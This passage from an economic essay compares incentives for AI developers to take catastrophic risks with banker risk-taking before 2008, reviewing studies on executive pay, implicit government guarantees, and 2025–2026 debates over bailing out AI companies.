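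This reasoning is sound only if the rival's release would replace the developer's own. If both companies plan a release and each system carries an independent 1% risk, the total risk is 1.99%. One company can reduce it to 1% by holding back, which removes nearly all the risk its own release would have added. Even if the rival's release would be a pure replacement, a one-in-ten chance that holding back makes a difference is worth $8 trillion to everyone. "Someone else will do it" explains why a selfish developer goes ahead, but it is a poor excuse unless the developer is almost certain that holding back would change nothing.

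The economist in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* argues that competition could keep companies racing even if everyone saw the danger and would give up a good deal of wealth to reduce it. One commenter accepted this for an employee, whom the company can replace, but doubted it for a chief executive, who controls where the money goes. The distinction is fair, but a chief executive can redirect only their own company, not its competitors. The economist suggests letting AI companies agree to slow down, which competition law normally discourages. Another commenter replied that each company would then have a strong incentive to break the agreement.

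### What a surviving company would lose

Less drastic accidents would leave developers alive but possibly much poorer. Their owners could lose their shares, as many bank executives did in 2008, though AI staff who have already sold some would lose less. Customers would punish frequent failures too. Altman told Anderson that "a good product is a safe product," since nobody will use an AI agent that might empty their bank account. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, agrees that competition should make companies fix ordinary, visible faults. He doubts that it does much for rare catastrophes, because customers can't easily see which company has prevented one. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in the gap.)

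Owning shares also gives people a reason to hurry. Suppose extra testing would delay a release and create a 5% chance that a rival takes the market and makes an $800 billion company worthless. The delay costs the owners $40 billion on average, while a 1% chance of a ruinous catastrophe costs them $8 billion. Trout thinks that managers at many AI startups notice the threat of falling behind more than any other threat to the company's survival. If so, giving managers more shares could make them less careful.

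Developers would also bear the cost of the public's reaction to an accident. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the backlash from the public and regulators hurt the profits of the whole American nuclear industry and slowed its growth. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all of its reactors for several years. Trout expects that a serious AI accident could likewise hurt every developer, including careful ones.

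This could be a powerful deterrent against accidents of moderate size, if the government responds with stricter rules and not a rescue. Suppose there are five developers worth $800 billion each, one causes $10 billion of harm, and the backlash cuts the value of all five by 20%. The company responsible pays the $10 billion and loses another $160 billion, so the accident costs it 17 times the harm to the victims.

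The same backlash adds no further deterrent against a $5 trillion cyberattack, because the attack would bankrupt the company responsible anyway. In the smaller accident, the four competitors together lose $640 billion, which is 80% of the cost of the backlash. A company that cuts corners therefore keeps all of the savings while its competitors bear most of the damage to the industry's reputation.

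Competitors therefore have good reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators came to see themselves as "hostages of each other" and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and reports on how well their owners run them. It once forced out two top executives of a plant owner by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout considers it an unusually effective case of an industry policing itself, though he adds that the regulator's power to revoke licenses was an important backstop.

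Yet the operators had also depended on a shared reputation before 1979, and they created the institute only after the accident. Fear of a backlash can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. The AI industry might learn from its first serious accident, as the nuclear industry did, if it can survive that accident.

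### How far the objection succeeds

The objection is strongest for investment losses. When AI companies fall in value, their shareholders lose money at once, and no court has to find fault first. A slump can also hurt lenders and people like the laid-off builder, but shareholders can't profit from the collapse of their own shares.

This view holds for a catastrophe that money can compensate, up to the point where the company fails. Owners may be very careful about accidents that would cost them a fifth of their wealth, but limited liability still protects them from paying for harm beyond what the company is worth.

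Developers would die in a human extinction too, which gives them a strong reason not to cause one knowingly. They have much less reason to turn down a lucrative project with a 1% risk of extinction, especially if they think the true risk is lower or expect a rival to go first. The other 8 billion people would bear the same risk, but most of them would never receive the reward.

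## Did pay and public guarantees cause the risk-taking before 2008?

Economists still dispute whether bankers took extreme risks before 2008 because other people would bear the losses, as the comparison with AI developers assumes. Some blame pay that rewarded bankers before the losses appeared, and some blame lenders who charged large banks too little interest because they expected the state to rescue those banks. Others think most bankers believed that house prices would not collapse, and would have taken much the same risks with their own money. The dispute matters for AI because making developers pay for disasters does little to restrain those who don't expect one.

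### What executives took out of Bear Stearns and Lehman

James Cayne ran Bear Stearns until January 2008. His shares in the firm were worth $963 million at their peak a year earlier, and he got $61 million for them after it collapsed. Richard Fuld, the head of Lehman Brothers, lost $931 million on paper. Several commentators concluded that pay could not explain the risks these men took, since nobody would gamble with that much of his own money if he saw the danger.

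To check this story, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, added up what each firm's five top executives had already taken out since 2000. They used the firms' pay disclosures and the reports that insiders must file when they trade their own company's shares. The figures are in January 2009 dollars and leave out salaries.

| Five top executives, 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
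|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327m | $164m |
| Net proceeds from shares and options | $1,106m | $850m |
| Value left after the collapse | $29m | $0 |
| Total | $1,462m | $1,014m |
| Value of their holdings at the start | $798m | $601m |
| Net gain | $664m | $413m |

The executives would have been much richer if their firms had survived, but as a group they still made large net gains. Shareholders who kept their shares throughout lost most of their money. Neither firm took back any bonuses. Both made executives wait up to five years before selling most share awards, but these executives had served long enough that they could sell older awards every year.

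The group totals don't show the large difference between the two chief executives, and "private gains" describes Fuld's decade much better than Cayne's. By the same method, Fuld gained $222 million and Cayne only $28 million, because Cayne kept about twice as many shares as he sold. If Cayne had sold everything in 2000, a return of just 1% a year after inflation would have earned him more than $28 million.

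Even so, an executive can lose a fortune in a collapse and still have had a reason to risk it. Suppose a risky strategy earns an executive $20 million in shares each year, a safe one earns $8 million, and the executive sells half of each award at once. If the risky bank fails after eight years, the executive loses $80 million of shares but keeps $80 million in cash. The safe strategy would have produced $64 million in total. (This ignores changes in the share price, which would make the risky strategy look even better until the collapse.)

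Bebchuk and colleagues concluded that the executives had an incentive to take too much risk, but were careful not to claim that the incentive changed any decision. Executives who saw no danger would have behaved the same way under any pay scheme. In 2007 the executives also kept many shares that they were free to sell, so they evidently didn't expect a collapse soon.

### Did banks do better when their chiefs owned more?

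Two failed firms can't show whether incentives made a difference without other firms to compare them with. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) compared 95 large American banks. If managers caused the trouble by gambling with their shareholders' money, banks whose CEOs had more of their own money at stake should have done better in the crisis.

They measured each chief executive's stake at the end of 2006 by how much the executive would gain if the bank's share price rose by 1%. The average gain was $1.1 million and the median about $0.5 million. They then looked at how each bank's shares performed from July 2007 to December 2008, allowing for the bank's size, its recent returns and how its share price compared with its book value.

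Banks whose chief executives had larger stakes did worse. A one-standard-deviation increase in the stake was associated with a return 9.6 percentage points lower. Neither stock options nor large cash bonuses were reliably linked to a bank's losses. The main result held without the investment banks, so Cayne and Fuld can't account for it. But the link between stakes and share returns was no longer statistically significant when stakes were measured as a percentage of the bank. It is therefore safer to conclude that large stakes failed to protect banks than that large stakes harmed them.

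The chiefs also lost a lot of money. The average loss on shares was $31.5 million, about half of what the average chief had held. A few enormous losses pull up that average; the median was $5.1 million. More than three-quarters of the chiefs reported no sales during the crisis, and a search of the trading records found no hedges against a fall. The typical bank chief doesn't closely match the economist Alan Blinder's description of executives flipping coins, with heads making them richer than Croesus and tails leaving them with a golden parachute that did the same.

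These results are compatible with *The Wages of Failure* because the two studies measure from different starting dates. A chief executive could lose half the value of his shares after 2006 and still have made money over the decade.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz compared banks only with one another, so they would have missed most of the effect if nearly every bank paid its managers in a way that encouraged risk. They also had data only on each bank's top five executives, not on the traders and mortgage staff below them.

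The more important limitation is that a chief executive whose interests match the shareholders' may still have interests that conflict with the public's. Merton's analysis implies that owners of a guaranteed bank can gain from risk at the guarantor's expense. In the earlier example of the bank with $3 billion of equity, the shareholders wanted the risky position as much as the traders did, and a chief executive who owned a large part of the bank would have wanted it too. The study therefore counts heavily against the theory that managers betrayed their shareholders, but not against the theory that managers and shareholders together took risks at everyone else's expense. Fahlenbrach and Stulz acknowledge this conflict with the public.

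### Did high pay cause the risk, or risk cause the high pay?

Bear Stearns, Lehman, AIG and the mortgage lender Countrywide paid their executives unusually well for firms of their size and type, and all four got into severe trouble. Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015) argue in *Yesterday's Heroes* that the risks such firms took led to the high pay, rather than the pay causing the risks.

In this argument, a manager dislikes risk but must own part of the firm to have a reason to work hard. The manager will take the job only if the pay covers what another job would offer, the effort involved, and a risk premium of ½γβ²σ². Here γ is how strongly the manager dislikes risk, β is the fraction of the firm the manager owns, and σ² is the variance of the firm's results. If two firms give their managers equal stakes but one has twice the variance, that firm must pay twice the risk premium. High pay would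 then be compensation for working at a risky firm.

To test this, they collected data on 349 financial firms from 1992 to 2008. One of their measures of risk was how strongly a firm's shares moved with the whole stock market, which helps to detect firms that do well in normal times and fail in a crash. They measured risk in the year before the pay and, for 260 firms, also in the year the firm first listed its shares. The median listing year was 1987, so later bonuses could hardly have caused that risk. After allowing for size and type, firms one standard deviation riskier in the previous year paid their top executives 0.27 standard deviations more. Firms that were riskier when they listed also tended to pay more.

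Tuck School of Business' *Did Excessive Pay Contribute to the Financial Crisis?* describes an account in which bosses were "highly paid servants, doing the bidding of the shareholders." This account fits the evidence that large investment institutions owned more of the risky, high-paying firms, and that board independence and takeover defenses had no clear connection with pay or risk. If powerful managers had instead been setting their own pay and taking risks against their owners' wishes, the best-paid and riskiest firms should have had weak boards, strong takeover defenses and few professional investors watching them.

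The evidence can't rule out that pay also mattered. A firm might have had both a taste for risk and generous bonuses since its founding, each reinforcing the other. A firm's share price movements in 1987 are also weak evidence of why it bought a particular mortgage security in 2006. Like the comparison of bank chiefs, the study mainly gives reason to suspect the owners rather than the managers. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) note that American and European rules on bankers' pay after the crisis were based on the assumption that pay had led to excessive risk-taking. None of these three studies confirms that assumption.

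### What mortgage managers did with their own homes

If the people who built and traded mortgage securities knew that house prices would crash, they should have been careful with their own houses. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this with public property records. They picked 400 midlevel managers, such as traders and vice presidents, from the attendance list of a securitization conference in Las Vegas in early 2006. They compared them with 400 analysts who covered large companies outside homebuilding and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in real estate.

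The mortgage managers sold homes slightly less often than the analysts in each year from 2004 to 2006. They also bought more in 2005, making 12 purchases of second or more expensive homes for every 100 homeowners among them, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. The gap with the lawyers could have been chance, but the gap with the analysts remained after adjusting for age and for whether people already owned several homes. The gap with the analysts was also wider in Southern California, where prices rose and fell further, than around New York, though the Californian comparison drew on only 52 people. Over the whole decade, the mortgage managers did worse on their home trades than either other group.

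They might have been spending their bonuses, since the average income on their mortgage applications rose by 37% between the early 2000s and the boom. But if they had thought the good years were about to end, one would expect them to have bought more modest homes relative to their income than other people did, and they did not. They also sold many of these homes in 2007–2009, which suggests that they had expected their high incomes to last.

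The study makes it hard to believe that midlevel managers generally foresaw a crash and carried on for the bonuses. The economics blog post *Further evidence that the housing crisis was about screwy beliefs* (Marginal Revolution, 2014) went further than the study did by citing it as evidence against moral hazard. The managers did not have subprime mortgages themselves, so a manager could have been optimistic about expensive houses in Connecticut and privately doubtful about the loans in a particular security. Property records also can't show whether some managers had bet against housing in other ways.

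Other bankers were at least as confident in public. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano of AIG Financial Products told investors that he could hardly imagine a reasonable scenario in which the unit would lose even $1 on its mortgage deals. It lost $11.5 billion that year. Cassano had strong reasons to reassure investors, so his statement is weaker evidence of sincere belief than a manager's purchase of a second home with their own money.

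Cheng, Raina and Xiong point out that mistaken beliefs and bad incentives can reinforce each other. The earlier example of the bank shows one way this can happen. Its shareholders would keep the risky position if the chance of disaster were below 23% a year, but the position is worthwhile for everyone together only if that chance is below about 3%. Suppose the bank's managers think the chance is between 1% and 10%. They would keep the position anywhere in that range, so they gain nothing by paying for research to find the true figure. The public needs that research because the position is worth keeping at 1% but far too risky at 10%. Such a bank could remain sincerely ignorant for years because it would not bear most of the losses if it were wrong.

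### Charles Prince and the pressure to keep lending

In July 2007 Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, told the Financial Times that things would get complicated when the music stopped, but that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance." He added that Citigroup was still dancing. He was talking about loans for corporate buyouts, not mortgages. He resigned that November as Citigroup faced billions of dollars in mortgage losses.

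Prince's remark is hard to explain by mistaken belief alone, because he openly acknowledged that the boom could end. He also didn't mention a bonus or a rescue. He seems to have meant that a bank that stopped lending would lose its clients to competitors that continued. Rajan had described this herding two years earlier. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also consider whether bank chiefs kept expanding their subprime business because they feared losing their jobs if they didn't.

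A bank chief executive can face strong pressure to keep lending even if they think a crash is likely. If a boom has a 20% chance of ending each year, it has a 51% chance of lasting at least three more years. A chief executive who stops lending today therefore has about an even chance of reporting worse profits than every competitor for at least three years before the crash, and the board may not wait that long.

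The remark shows that a banker could see some of the danger, own a lot of his bank's shares and still think he had no choice. But "everyone else was doing it" is a convenient excuse, and a single remark can't establish how much competition contributed to the crisis.

### Measuring a guarantee that no law mentions

The interest rates that banks pay can reveal an implicit guarantee. Lenders charge a bank extra interest, called a spread, because it might not repay them in full. If lenders only want to break even, the spread is roughly p × L × (1 − b). Here p is the annual chance that the bank becomes insolvent, L is the share of the loan that lenders would then lose without help, and b is the chance that the state would rescue them.

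Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of becoming insolvent each year, and its lenders would then lose half of their money. If lenders expected no rescue, they would charge an extra 1 percentage point of interest to cover the expected loss. If they think a rescue is 60% likely, they will accept 0.4 points. A bank with $500 billion of this debt would save $3 billion a year. Economists call this saving an implicit subsidy, even though the government pays nothing in most years.

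The hard part is estimating what a bank would have paid to borrow without the guarantee. Economists can compare large banks with smaller ones that seem equally risky, or use credit ratings that separate a bank's own strength from the state support it might receive. They can also use a bank's share price and debts to estimate roughly how close it is to insolvency, and therefore what its debt ought to cost. Share prices help here because shareholders usually lose heavily even in a rescue. All of these methods can go wrong. For instance, investors may accept lower interest from a large bank simply because its bonds are easier to resell.

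The IMF's *Big Banks Benefit From Government Subsidies* (2014) estimated that government subsidies to the most important global banks in 2012 could have been as much as $300 billion in the euro area and $70 billion in the United States, though the estimates varied with the method. These figures are from four years after the rescues, so they don't measure what lenders expected when banks were buying mortgages in 2005.

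A more revealing test is how much the spread rises when a bank becomes riskier. If lenders expect a rescue, they have little reason to charge a dangerous bank much more than a safe one. Acharya and Anginer found that spreads responded less to risk at large financial firms than at small ones before the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled American financial regulation. Spreads at large financial firms also responded less than those at large companies outside finance, so size alone doesn't explain the result. After 2012 the difference between large and small firms disappeared.

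Forssbæck and Nielsen found a similar pattern among 123 American bank holding companies between 2004 and 2013. When a bailout was more likely, spreads on subordinated debt, which banks repay only after most of their other debts, responded less to risk. The effect vanished when they dropped the largest banks from the sample.

These comparisons help separate the effect of guarantees from that of mistaken beliefs. If lenders had simply thought banking was safe, they should have ignored risk at small banks too. But they charged small banks more for risk, which suggests they expected the state to treat large banks differently.

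Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2019), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, noted that big banks' spreads were much higher after the crisis than before, even though the banks had more capital and should have been safer. The likely explanation is that lenders had stopped counting on a rescue. In the final version of the paper, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) estimated that, for the same risk of insolvency, the largest American banks' costs of borrowing from other institutions in wholesale markets were about 170% higher than before the crisis.

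In the simple formula above, if L stayed the same, a 170% rise in the spread means that (1 − b) grew to 2.7 times its earlier value. This would happen if the chance of a rescue fell from 75% to about 33%, for example. Because the chance can't fall below zero, lenders must have thought before the crisis that a rescue was at least 63% likely. This rough calculation shows how large the change in expectations might have been.

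The American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025) notes that many people had feared the rescues of 2008 would make lenders more confident of the next one. The decline in that confidence suggests that Lehman's failure, or the new rules for winding up a failing bank, influenced lenders more than the rescues did. In EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?*, which draws on the same research, Duffie warns that nobody knows whether governments would make lenders bear the losses the next time a big bank nears failure.

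Duffie argues that the prospect of a bailout lowered large banks' borrowing costs and led them to grow rapidly. This could have happened even if nobody at the banks was thinking about a rescue. Bankers who were too optimistic about housing would have built smaller positions if their lenders had charged two or three times as much for the risk. Cheap borrowing doesn't prove that guarantees caused the risk-taking, but guarantees may have mattered most by letting mistaken bankers borrow so much.

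Lenders can charge for a risk only if they see it. Many trusted the top credit ratings on mortgage securities, so some would probably have lent too cheaply even without any hope of a rescue.

### What each explanation would mean for AI

The best-supported findings are that most senior bankers and mortgage managers did not foresee the crash, and that lenders treated the largest banks as partly protected by the state. The evidence that bonuses changed bankers' behavior is much weaker. Some executives had a clear incentive to take too much risk, but none of these studies showed that the incentive changed a decision. The explanations also overlap. An optimistic banker might expand a mortgage business because competitors were doing so, using money from lenders who expected a rescue, with the approval of shareholders who could lose only what they had invested.

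The explanation that managers were mainly cheating their shareholders has the least support in the banking data. If it were correct, the closest parallel in AI would be an executive who sells shares before a product's harm appears, and requiring executives to hold larger stakes for longer would be a promising remedy.

The AI comparison is stronger if bank shareholders wanted the risks too. In the earlier example of a release that could lead to a $5 trillion cyberattack, the owners would want to go ahead even with no bonus, dishonest manager or expected bailout. Giving the chief executive more shares would only add to the reasons to agree with them.

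If AI developers take risks because they mistakenly believe the danger is small, they look less like people who exploit others, but they are no safer. The mortgage managers who bought second homes in 2005 stood to lose their own money in a crash, and that didn't make them cautious. AI developers could likewise misjudge the risk of human extinction, even though they would die too. However, this explanation fits some AI leaders poorly. Cassano could hardly imagine losing a dollar, whereas Dario Amodei has put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

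Amodei's position is closer to Prince's, since both men described a danger while their companies carried on. If competition was a main cause of the crisis, the parallel applies to all three kinds of loss, because a developer that holds back alone may lose customers and staff without making the public much safer. Changing one executive's pay or beliefs would not remove that competitive pressure.

The studies of guarantees apply most directly to investment losses, because AI companies could raise money too cheaply if their lenders and shareholders expect a government bailout.

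## Would governments rescue AI companies?

No American law commits the government to rescuing AI companies, and in November 2025 both the head of OpenAI and the White House's AI adviser said there should be no bailout. Lenders could still expect one, because the government rescued AIG without having promised to, and AIG's swap customers got all their money.

A government might rescue an AI company after a market crash or after an accident. Developers who expect a rescue after a crash will probably borrow and build too much. Expecting a rescue after an accident matters more for safety, because it gives developers less reason to prevent one.

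### The "backstop" episode

OpenAI asked for federal help well before anyone called such help a bailout. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, listed the requests in a letter to Sam Altman (Senator Warren's office, 2026). In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House science office for tax credits and loans for companies building AI infrastructure. On October 27 it wrote again to ask the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers. It also suggested "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" for American manufacturers, including makers of the grid equipment that data centers need.

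On November 5 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in an interview that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies finance their chips. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered, "Exactly." She retracted the remark after a public outcry. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that there would be "no federal bailout of AI."

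A few weeks later Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal "would risk recession." The Open Markets Institute took this as an early hint of a case for a bailout. Sacks had not proposed one, but governments usually justify rescues by saying that the economy would suffer without them. Others were already arguing against a bailout. Common Dreams reported that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez opposed rescuing AI firms while Americans were being denied health care.

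In her January 2026 letter, Warren pointed out that Altman had turned down guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers but not industry-wide guarantees, which would also help OpenAI. The company had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and its revenue was running at $20 billion a year. She calculated that even if OpenAI met its own forecasts, its revenue could fall $300 billion short of those commitments. The calculation leaves out OpenAI's other costs and any money it raises from investors. Warren objected to taxpayers carrying the risk while executives and shareholders took the profit, but not to tax credits or loan guarantees in general.

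A loan guarantee can encourage more risk-taking than a tax credit. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and will be worth $15 billion if demand for AI grows and nothing if it doesn't. Without help, the owners would build only if the chance of success were above 67%. A 35% credit cuts their cost to $6.5 billion, so they would build at any chance above 43%. If the government instead guarantees an $8 billion loan and the owners put in $2 billion, they would build at any chance above 29%, ignoring interest. At a 50% chance of success, the credit costs the government $3.5 billion and the guarantee costs $4 billion on average. But the guarantee is easier to approve because it costs nothing until the project fails.

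### Why AI companies might be allowed to fail

Those who think a rescue would be unnecessary argue mainly that technology companies are replaceable. The Open Markets Institute points out that these companies don't hold the money people use to pay bills, so they can go through ordinary bankruptcy without freezing anyone's bank account. Their chips and data centers would still work under new owners. They also employ few people for their size. Nvidia and Alphabet together have about 230,000 employees, fewer than General Motors had in 2008, and OpenAI had roughly 4,000 in early 2026.

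The government did not prop up the internet companies that failed in the early 2000s, even though a painful recession followed. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, a paper from a Vanderbilt University policy group, recalls that investors launched 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies around the turn of the century and that 4,800 of them were gone by mid-2003. The Nasdaq share index lost 80% of its value.

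The rescue of the carmakers complicates this argument. General Motors and Chrysler weren't banks, yet the government gave them about $80 billion. It also put both through bankruptcy, lending them money to keep operating while they restructured their debts. Bankruptcy can therefore be part of a rescue, so a policy of letting companies go bankrupt doesn't determine how much the public pays.

The two reports also differ widely on how much the economy depends on AI. Ramzanali cites an estimate that AI-related investment produced over 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025. The Open Markets Institute cites later data suggesting that AI added little or nothing to GDP that year. Part of the gap probably comes from imports, because companies buy much of their equipment abroad and that spending doesn't add to American output. If so, a collapse in AI spending would hurt American production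 less than the 90% estimate implies, though it could still do great damage through share prices and debt.

Investors suffered some such losses in 2026. *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (Dayen, 2026) describes a hedge fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that lost 67% in July after betting heavily on AI. The fund sold nearly all its shares to Citadel Securities, a private trading firm. By the end of July, the Nasdaq had fallen at least 10% from its peak for the second time that year, and SpaceX had lost as much market value since June as all of Tesla was worth. Politicians responded mainly by promising not to pay for a crash.

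### Who would be hurt besides the shareholders

Debt is the main reason to doubt those promises. Ramzanali distinguishes a bust that stays mostly within the technology industry from one that spreads to the whole economy, as the mortgage crisis did. He thinks an AI bust could spread because AI companies have borrowed from almost every kind of lender, often in ways outsiders can't see. Meta, for example, arranged for a separate company to borrow the money for a $27 billion data center in Louisiana, so the debt does not appear in Meta's accounts. Technology companies had moved at least $120 billion of debt off their books in this way.

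Much of this money comes from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system. The word "private" is misleading, because the funds invest on behalf of pension plans, retirement accounts and life insurers. The companies also depend on one another. Ramzanali describes an $8 billion data center for Anthropic. Google guarantees the data center's debt, owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing. If Anthropic got into trouble, Google could lose its investment, a customer and the money it guaranteed at the same time.

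Dayen argues that a partial bailout already exists through life insurance. Private equity firms own both funds that lend to AI projects and life insurers that buy such loans. If an insurer fails, a state guaranty fund pays its policyholders, usually up to a legal limit. Other insurers finance the guaranty funds, and many states let them deduct the payments from their taxes, so taxpayers may cover part of the cost. The AI company receives none of this money. But retirees who expect the guaranty fund to pay have little reason to check what their insurer owns, so the insurer can lend to AI projects at lower interest rates than careful customers would allow. Deposit insurance similarly gives bank customers little reason to check how their bank lends.

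The government might also rescue an AI company for defense reasons. In 1971 it rescued Lockheed, then the nation's largest defense contractor, because it considered the company essential to national security. The military's Maven system has used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets, so an administration could make a similar case for a failing AI developer. In a report, the Open Markets Institute argues that chatbots are too unreliable for life-or-death decisions and that targeted research money would cover any real military need. The argument about reliability is weaker now because AI systems have improved a great deal since the report came out. The argument about funding is more convincing, because the military could pay for the models it uses without rescuing the developer's investors.

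Hospitals, courts and airports might also suffer if their AI or cloud supplier shut down. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted such services, causing serious harm within hours or days. A government would have to keep essential systems running through a bankruptcy, but it could still let the shareholders lose everything.

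If lenders to AI projects expect the government to ensure they are paid in full, as it did for AIG's swap customers, they will charge too little interest, even if shareholders are not protected. The government is more likely to rescue insurers, pension funds or banks that hold AI debt than a developer's owners, but developers would still benefit from the cheaper loans.

Analysts at J.P. Morgan have listed government as a possible source of money for AI infrastructure. They expected companies to spend $5 trillion on it over five years. After estimating what each part of the capital markets could supply, they were $1.4 trillion short and labeled the gap "Need for Alternative Capital/Government." They did not report that any government had promised the money.

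### Can Congress promise not to pay?

On October 28, 2026, two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, unveiled a resolution against rescuing AI companies. Luckey (2026), in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*, reported that it also covers financial firms that fail because of their AI investments. Those firms are more likely candidates for a rescue than the AI companies. According to Manríquez (2026), in *‘Let Them Fail’*, the resolution opposes emergency lending by the Federal Reserve, injections of capital and debt guarantees. Failing AI companies would go through bankruptcy, and executives who took excessive risks would have to give up their gains, including any yachts and survival bunkers bought with them. Workers would get unemployment insurance and other aid.

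Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, made the same case that November in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, "No AI Company Is Too Big to Fail" (Schiff, 2026). He wrote that Congress must make clear that taxpayers would not fund a bailout. Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) relayed a report that he planned to introduce a Senate resolution. On December 1 he released a video, *AI Isn't Too Big to Fail*, warning of a financial crisis if technology companies couldn't pay back their investors. Some conservatives also like the idea, and Bolt (2026), in *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, urged Republicans to embrace it.

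The House resolution would not bind anyone, even if it passed. Manríquez explains that the Federal Reserve can make emergency loans with the Treasury secretary's approval and no new vote in Congress. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act bars the Fed from using this power to save a single failing firm, but in 2020 the Fed set up broad programs open to many borrowers. A program for every data center owner might therefore be legal, even though a loan to one developer would not be. Congress would have to change the law to prevent such a program, and a later Congress could reverse that change.

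A promise never to rescue lenders is hard to keep because, once a crisis has begun, a rescue may cost less than letting them fail. Imagine that the failure of a group of AI lenders would cost the economy $500 billion and rescuing them would cost taxpayers $100 billion. A government that had promised never to pay would save the country $400 billion by breaking its word. Refusing to pay might discourage reckless lending in the next boom, but layoffs would start immediately, years before that benefit arrived.

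The government has broken a firmer commitment than this. Federal law insures bank deposits up to $250,000 per account. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, nearly 90% of its deposits were above the limit, and regulators decided over a weekend to protect all the bank's deposits. The Open Markets Institute calls this a covert bailout of technology investors and thinks other banks were in no real danger. If so, the precedent is worrying, because the government rescued depositors who weren't essential to the economy.

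### Would public ownership help?

Ramzanali opposes a bailout, but says any relief should bring the public something in return, such as shares in the company. Giving up shares would make a rescue less attractive to the existing owners. When the government took its 80% of AIG, the old shareholders were left with about a fifth of the company. The requirement would do less to discourage lenders, since a company that survives with public money can keep paying its debts.

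Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the public to own shares in major AI companies before any crisis. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, would give Americans a direct stake through a federal fund. He estimated that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion.

Owning shares would give the public part of the profits, but it would not by itself make developers more careful. In the earlier example of a release that could lead to a $5 trillion cyberattack, the owners of an $800 billion developer had an expected gain of $11.8 billion, and the public had an expected loss of $42 billion. If a public fund owned half the company, it would receive $5.9 billion of that expected gain. The private owners would still want to go ahead, because the fund would halve both their gains and their losses.

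A fund with enough votes could block the release. It would also own $400 billion of shares whose value depended on the company's success, so the government might hesitate to regulate the company strictly or let it fail. Public ownership could therefore strengthen an implicit guarantee, even though its supporters want it for other reasons.

### Help after an accident

Trout's article on AI insurance deals with accidents rather than market crashes. It calls this form of moral hazard "charity hazard", which means taking more risk because the public is expected to help after a disaster. For this to arise in AI, according to Trout, the disaster must be large enough to force an emergency response, and the government must consider the industry important enough to the economy or national security to prop up afterward.

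He thinks the first condition holds until someone rules out the worst accidents that experts warn about, such as AI agents crippling infrastructure. The second seems increasingly likely, because administrations of both parties have come to treat AI as critical. These conditions make a rescue possible, but they don't show that one is likely or that developers are counting on it.

Besides giving cash to a bankrupt company, the government might contain the damage itself, pay relief to victims, or give the developer cheap loans and generous contracts so that it recovers faster. A government can also bill the company. Trout looked briefly at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found that the companies responsible had received little charity of this kind, although they had relied on the government's emergency services and money in the meantime.

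How much this weakens the incentive to be careful depends on who gets the help. The owners in the cyberattack example would go ahead at any chance of catastrophe below 2.4% if they expected to lose their entire $800 billion. If they expected a rescue to leave them with half of it, they would accept a chance of up to 4.8%. Testing that cut the risk from 1% to 0.5% would then be worth $2.1 billion to them, instead of $4.1 billion.

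If the government paid victims the $4.2 trillion that the company couldn't afford, the owners would be no better off, because they would already have lost all they had. Relief for victims weakens a developer's incentive to prevent accidents only when the developer could have paid. For example, if an accident did $10 billion of harm that the developer could pay for, and the government covered $4 billion without asking for it back, the developer would save $4 billion. Governments can therefore compensate the victims of an enormous accident without encouraging another, as long as they don't also help the company.

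A rescue after a market crash has no such direct effect, because a company that caused an accident would still have to pay for it. The indirect effects could make accidents more or less likely. Cheap money would let more companies build powerful systems sooner, which could intensify the race between them. But Trout describes a model in which companies that fear failing from low profits spend too little on safety. He also cites studies that found less safe products or more workplace injuries at struggling companies. Protecting a developer from a slump might make it more careful, since it would have more future profits to lose in an accident.

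| What the government does | Who gains | Effect on the incentive to prevent accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees data center loans | Lenders and borrowers | Indirect, in either direction |
| Rescues investors after a market crash | Investors | Indirect, in either direction |
| Rescues a developer after an accident | Its owners and lenders | Weakens it |
| Pays victims without billing the developer | Victims, and the developer if it could have paid | Weakens it only for harm the developer could have paid for |

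Trout adds that a bailout and a public backlash are partly incompatible. If the public turned on AI after a serious accident, as it turned on nuclear power after Three Mile Island, a generous rescue would be less likely. But an industry can get both, as banks did when they received public money in 2008 and faced stricter rules in 2010. A government could also punish the developer responsible while supporting its competitors.

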